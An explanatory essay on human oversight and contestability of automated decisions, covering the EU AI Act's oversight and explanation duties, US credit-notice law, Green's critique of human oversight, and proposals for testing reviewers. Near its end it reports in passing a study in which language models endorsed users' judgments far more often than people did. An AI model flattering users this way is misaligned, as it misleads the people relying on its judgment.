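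The right's start date is less clear. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many high-risk rules, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date did not change, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, does not include Article 86 among the 11 changes it lists.

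The right therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, a lender could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation under Article 86. A court may have to settle this.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, replaces the UK version of Article 22 and lets organisations make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". An employee who approves everything rightly does not count as meaningful involvement,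 but an outsider can rarely see how carefully an employee looked at a file.

US credit law applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a refused applicant. The notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days.

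This works best for disputes about facts. An applicant whose notice gives "late payments" as a reason can look up the payments and find that they belong to someone else. The baker's notice might list "insufficient income", which is true, but the baker has no general federal right to have a person consider the broken oven.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said in 2022 and 2023 circulars that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to justify giving vague reasons. For example, a lender that bases a decision on particular purchases should not just write "purchasing history". The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance can't remove it.

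### How can an operator get a fault fixed?

An officer who overrides a wrong output corrects only that decision. Unless somebody also reports the fault, the software will make the same mistake with similar applicants.

A single operator may not recognise a fault as a pattern. Suppose a lender's software misreads severance pay as no income in one of every 500 files. An officer who reviews 60 files a day would see this about once every eight working days, and might put it down to chance. Twenty officers would together see about 50 cases a month. If officers record a reason for each override, someone who reads the records could spot the problem within weeks.

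A useful record contains the system's output, the operator's decision, the reason, the evidence and the software version. Without the version, the vendor may be unable to reproduce the error. Recording should take seconds, and the lender should not use the records mainly to find officers who disagree too often, because officers will probably then stop disagreeing.

The operator then needs to find out what happened, which the statistics tutors mostly couldn't do. A lender could keep the 50 severance cases and run them through each new version of the software to check whether the vendor had fixed the fault. Running a set of ordinary cases as well would show whether the fix had broken something else.

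Contracts can limit how far operators and affected people can contest an output. A bank that buys a credit score can disregard it for one applicant but can't correct it, so the applicant will face the same score at the next bank. The vendor may refuse to disclose the formula, provide logs or let customers publish test results. Some makers of electronic health record software used to restrict what customers could say about faults, but US rules issued in 2020 now require makers of certified software to let users discuss safety problems.

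Teachers in Houston faced several of these obstacles at once. Their school district evaluated them partly with scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify a score. Even a known error in one teacher's data was hard to correct, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might have changed other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, and the parties then settled.

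A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It could insist on access to logs, permission to test the system, a deadline for responding to fault reports, and the right to pass explanations on to the people affected and to courts. Small deployers, such as a family farm, may have to accept standard terms. A grower also can't use Article 22 to contest the loss of a crop, because it covers decisions about people. But the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users obtain data from their connected machines, so a greenhouse grower could use temperature and valve records to show what a controller did, though not why.

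### Does human review correct errors or just seem fairer?

People tend to view a decision more favourably when a person takes part in it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined this at Delft University of Technology, using a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Nearly all judged the integrity of the process partly by how it reached its conclusions, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken. One asked how the size of a flat and a neighbour's complaint could prove anything.

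The researchers then asked 223 online participants to assess an imaginary case. In some versions, software decided by itself to send the owner a warning. In others, it only flagged the property, and a civil servant decided whether to send a warning. The software either applied rules or calculated a probability, and used either public records or camera footage.

Participants rated the process as more competent, caring and principled when a civil servant decided, and as fairer by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. They still didn't find it caring, giving it an average of −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −1.68 without the civil servant. Using rules instead of probabilities made no significant difference to how principled the process seemed, although the interviewees had wanted rules.

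Earlier experiments mostly found that adding a human made no difference to perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is because the human in those experiments only supervised the software, whereas the civil servant in their own study made the final decision. That is plausible, but they didn't directly compare the two roles.

These results don't show that the civil servant would correct any errors. Participants read about somebody else's case and never learned whether the property was illegal. They might have given the same ratings to a civil servant who approved every flag. A city could therefore get much of the benefit of looking fair by adding a reviewer who never changes an output.

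Helping people make their case may do more to correct errors. But an earlier study by Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and their co-authors found tensions between human involvement and quick decisions, and between considering personal circumstances and treating everyone consistently. Many people also need someone to help them understand a decision and write an appeal. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes the design of an interface that helps social counsellors understand and contest the output of a welfare-fraud detection system. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends more money for such intermediaries, and software that asks for more information when a case is close to the cut-off. Such a request would have given the baker a chance to mention the oven before the bank refused the loan.

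People rarely appeal, even when their chances look good. KFF, a US health-policy research group, reported that Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover mostly older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers thus reversed, at least partly, just under 10% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). Software did not make all of these decisions.

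The 82% success rate for appeals doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may have won by adding a missing document. To estimate how many of the other 2.8 million patients should have had their treatment approved, an insurer would have to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If reviewers rechecked 400 and found 40 wrong, the error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%, which would mean that roughly 200,000 to 370,000 of those patients were wrongly refused.

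## Should the law rely on human overseers?

Few people appeal wrong decisions, so lawmakers often want a person to catch them before they take effect. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, and divides the work between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

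- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or do both.

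The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and report the problem if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

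These duties cover much of what an overseer needs, including power and knowledge. But neither article specifies what share of errors overseers should catch, or expressly requires anyone to measure how many they do catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled even physicians trained to question AI.

### Which systems are covered, and from when?

The oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

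| System | How the Act treats it | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk use (Annex III) | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk product (Annex I, Section A) | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Advice on spraying, feeding or irrigation | Usually not high-risk | No |
| Weeding robots and other machinery | Annex I, Section B, since July 2026 | No, but machinery law must reflect Article 14 by 2 August 2028 |
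| Tractors | Annex I, Section B | No, but vehicle law should add similar requirements later |

National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The category covers people's creditworthiness, so a model that scores only companies appears to fall outside it.

For medical devices, the European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not cover Article 26.

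Most farm advice falls outside the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a "safety component" if its failure creates no health or safety risk. An irrigation planner would normally be outside the rules. If Wu had farmed in Europe, the app that recommended the wrong weedkiller for his sesame would probably have been outside them too.

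*EU AI Act and the Food System*, an academic analysis, finds that in farming the Act matters most for safety components in vehicles and other machinery. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists tractors in Section B, whose products mostly fall under their own laws, and the amendment moved machinery there too. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as relocated, not dropped, which is true of the manufacturer's duties. However, the list of articles that machinery law must reflect omits Article 26, so the AI Act would not require a farm to have a trained person with authority supervise its weeding robot, though workplace safety law might.

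Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a hospital could buy a new copy of an old scan-reading system in 2029 and still be exempt from the duties for it. It isn't obvious whether retraining a credit model on new data would count as a significant change.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* presents this as the deadline for all such systems, but the rule is in the paragraph on older systems. A benefits office that buys a newly released system in 2028 therefore probably has to comply from the start.

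### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works.

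An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Giving that employee real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people accept wrong outputs and override right ones. Police in London judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

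Under policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, overseers should generally be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that judges can already override algorithms, and that explanations often increase people's trust in wrong advice. Even people who don't simply defer to an algorithm pay more attention to whatever it highlights. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

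Green attributes these failures to a mismatch in which agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

A safeguard that doesn't work can still lead people to accept a bad system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

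Finally, the requirement shifts blame onto human operators. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a careful officer would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the operators because they chose to put such a system into use.

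### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

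| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would need experiments showing that this improves decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because it is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would do the job. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after adopting the algorithm.

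The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, requiring city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Operators would still be accountable for their work, but less so if the agency had no good reason to think they could do what it asked.

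Green's default requires proof that an algorithm works, but requires no such proof for staff who work without one. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than the usual two readers did. Waiting for proof can therefore lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Green's default makes most sense when an algorithm could do serious harm and the existing process works tolerably well.

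### How well do the replies hold up?

Defenders of oversight can reply that operators have information the model lacks. Green acknowledges a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) uses the same study to argue against abandoning oversight. The field experiments with loan officers also support this reply, because the officers did best when they had information to compare with the model's reasons.

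But information isn't enough. Judges have the case file and often the defendant in front of them, yet a study by Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Walter, found that following the algorithm would have considerably reduced incarceration without any loss of public safety. One possible reason is that a judge expects more blame for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone who wouldn't have.

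Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad when applied to operators with useful information and good incentives. But it fairly describes many experiments in which people had little information besides the system's output. Lawmakers can't tell in advance whether the staff of a particular office will resemble those operators or the people in the experiments, so the reply strengthens Green's case for testing.

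Another reply is that human involvement can protect dignity and accountability even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. People seem to care about this, as participants in the Delft experiment did, but a civil servant who approved everything might also have satisfied them.

Using human overseers to protect dignity can also lead to more wrong decisions. The loan officer who lowered a system's accuracy from 95% to 88.5% made 65 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, and the applicants who should have got loans would hardly feel respected. They need someone who will listen to them and can change the result. That is a reason to guarantee a hearing, which a quick look at every file doesn't provide. Green objects that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and the low rate of appeals against US health insurers supports this objection. A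 lender could reduce the burden by inviting applicants to add information before a refusal takes effect.

The reply is weaker on accountability. In Detroit, having human operators made it easier for the people who chose the system to avoid blame.

The most serious objection to Green's alternative is that institutions also fail. Robodebt went ahead despite the government lawyers' warning, and an agency determined to adopt a system can write itself a favourable report. Public review might have helped with Robodebt, because its flaw was easy to check, but it would help less with an opaque model. Green admits that involving the public in such decisions "remains an open challenge", and gives no evidence that agencies make better choices when they follow the proposed process. Green's own standard would require testing institutional oversight too.

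Still, the failures of institutions don't make individual overseers a better safeguard, because correcting one debt at a time would not have ended Robodebt.

### Who should answer for a failure?

Some proposals spread responsibility more widely. The EDPS guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that organisations should not add a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It recommends that they give operators enough time, fair working conditions and training, and that they audit the system and check samples of its decisions. The guidance covers rule-based software as well as AI, which matters because Robodebt caused harm without using AI.

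The EDPS guidance defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". This standard requires more than a qualified person and a stop button. However, the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so the guidance can't settle what "effectively" means in Article 14.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a system designer might watch for drift and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. This division also suggests how to allocate blame. Suppose that scan-reading software misses small bleeds on images from a new scanner, and a doctor fails to notice one:

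- If the provider knew about the weakness and left it out of the instructions, the provider is mostly to blame.
- If the instructions mentioned it and the hospital ignored them, the hospital is.
- If the hospital told the doctor to check these scans closely and allowed time for it, but the doctor didn't look, the doctor is.

When people share responsibility for catching errors, each may expect someone else to do it. A hospital can reduce this risk by making one manager responsible for measuring how many errors get past all the layers of oversight.

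*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to courts. Judges have more formal authority than almost any other operator, but the paper argues they may lack full control over AI systems and should not be solely responsible for them. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that would combine human design with human review. Such a body could compare hundreds of cases and might find a bias that no single judge would see. To protect judicial independence, it would have to leave individual verdicts to judges.

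*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) criticises Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter between one person and one system. Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with each other, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect. A doctor who is unsure about a scan might ask a colleague, but a precise-looking risk score can make that seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this.

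The example of the misread severance payments fits this view, because loan officers who compared notes would spot the fault sooner. But Banks offers a theory, without measurements showing that reviewers who work more closely together catch more errors. A lender could test this by having a randomly chosen half of its officers discuss doubtful files with a colleague.

### What would a test of oversight measure?

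Walter wanted the AI Act to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest version would compare the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. Walter also suggested testing whether feedback on past decisions helps. In an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback improved both.

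Green explicitly rejects simply removing the human, although Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon oversight. Both want evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. They differ more over what should happen when it fails a test. Walter would limit or prohibit the oversight, whereas Green would often have the agency improve the algorithm or stop using it. The better choice depends on which part is failing. An agency should remove the reviewers if its software reads a simple form correctly 99% of the time and they mostly introduce errors, but it should stop using police software that is wrong 96% of the time.

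Articles 14 and 26 as adopted don't include Walter's test, but the technical standards that delayed the high-risk rules are still being developed and could specify such a test. Until a deployer has evidence that its overseers catch enough errors, the law should not treat their presence as a reason to allow a system it would otherwise reject.

Overall accuracy is not enough to judge reviewers by. In an invented example, a benefits office tests its reviewers on 1,000 old claims for which senior staff have established the right answers. The software refuses 60 eligible people and pays 40 ineligible ones. The reviewers fix 20 of the wrong refusals and 35 of the wrong payments, but they also overturn 36 right answers, refusing 30 eligible people and paying 6 ineligible ones. Total errors fall from 100 to 81, while wrong refusals rise from 60 to 70.

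| Out of 1,000 claims | Software alone | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 919 |
| Eligible people refused | 60 | 70 |
| Ineligible people paid | 40 | 11 |

The reviewers make the system more accurate overall, but more eligible people go without money. A test should therefore count each kind of error separately and compare the results for different groups of claimants. It should also include reviewers working without the software, because the office might be better off without it.

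The test conditions should resemble the real job, with the usual number of files per day and rules for overrides. The office should check that an override changes the payment. It could also make the software worse halfway through the test, as Schlicker and colleagues did with the heart sounds, to see whether anyone notices.

Human review of very accurate software takes a long time to test. If the software is right 99% of the time, the office needs about 10,000 claims to see how reviewers handle 100 errors, which would take one person reviewing 60 claims a day about 167 days. Planting extra errors would shorten the test but probably make the reviewers look better than they are, because errors would be more common than in their real work.

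A good result may not last. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changes over time, so deployers should repeat the test after adoption. A small clinic couldn't run a large trial by itself, but it could rely on the provider's trial at similar clinics and then plant a few known errors among its own cases each month.
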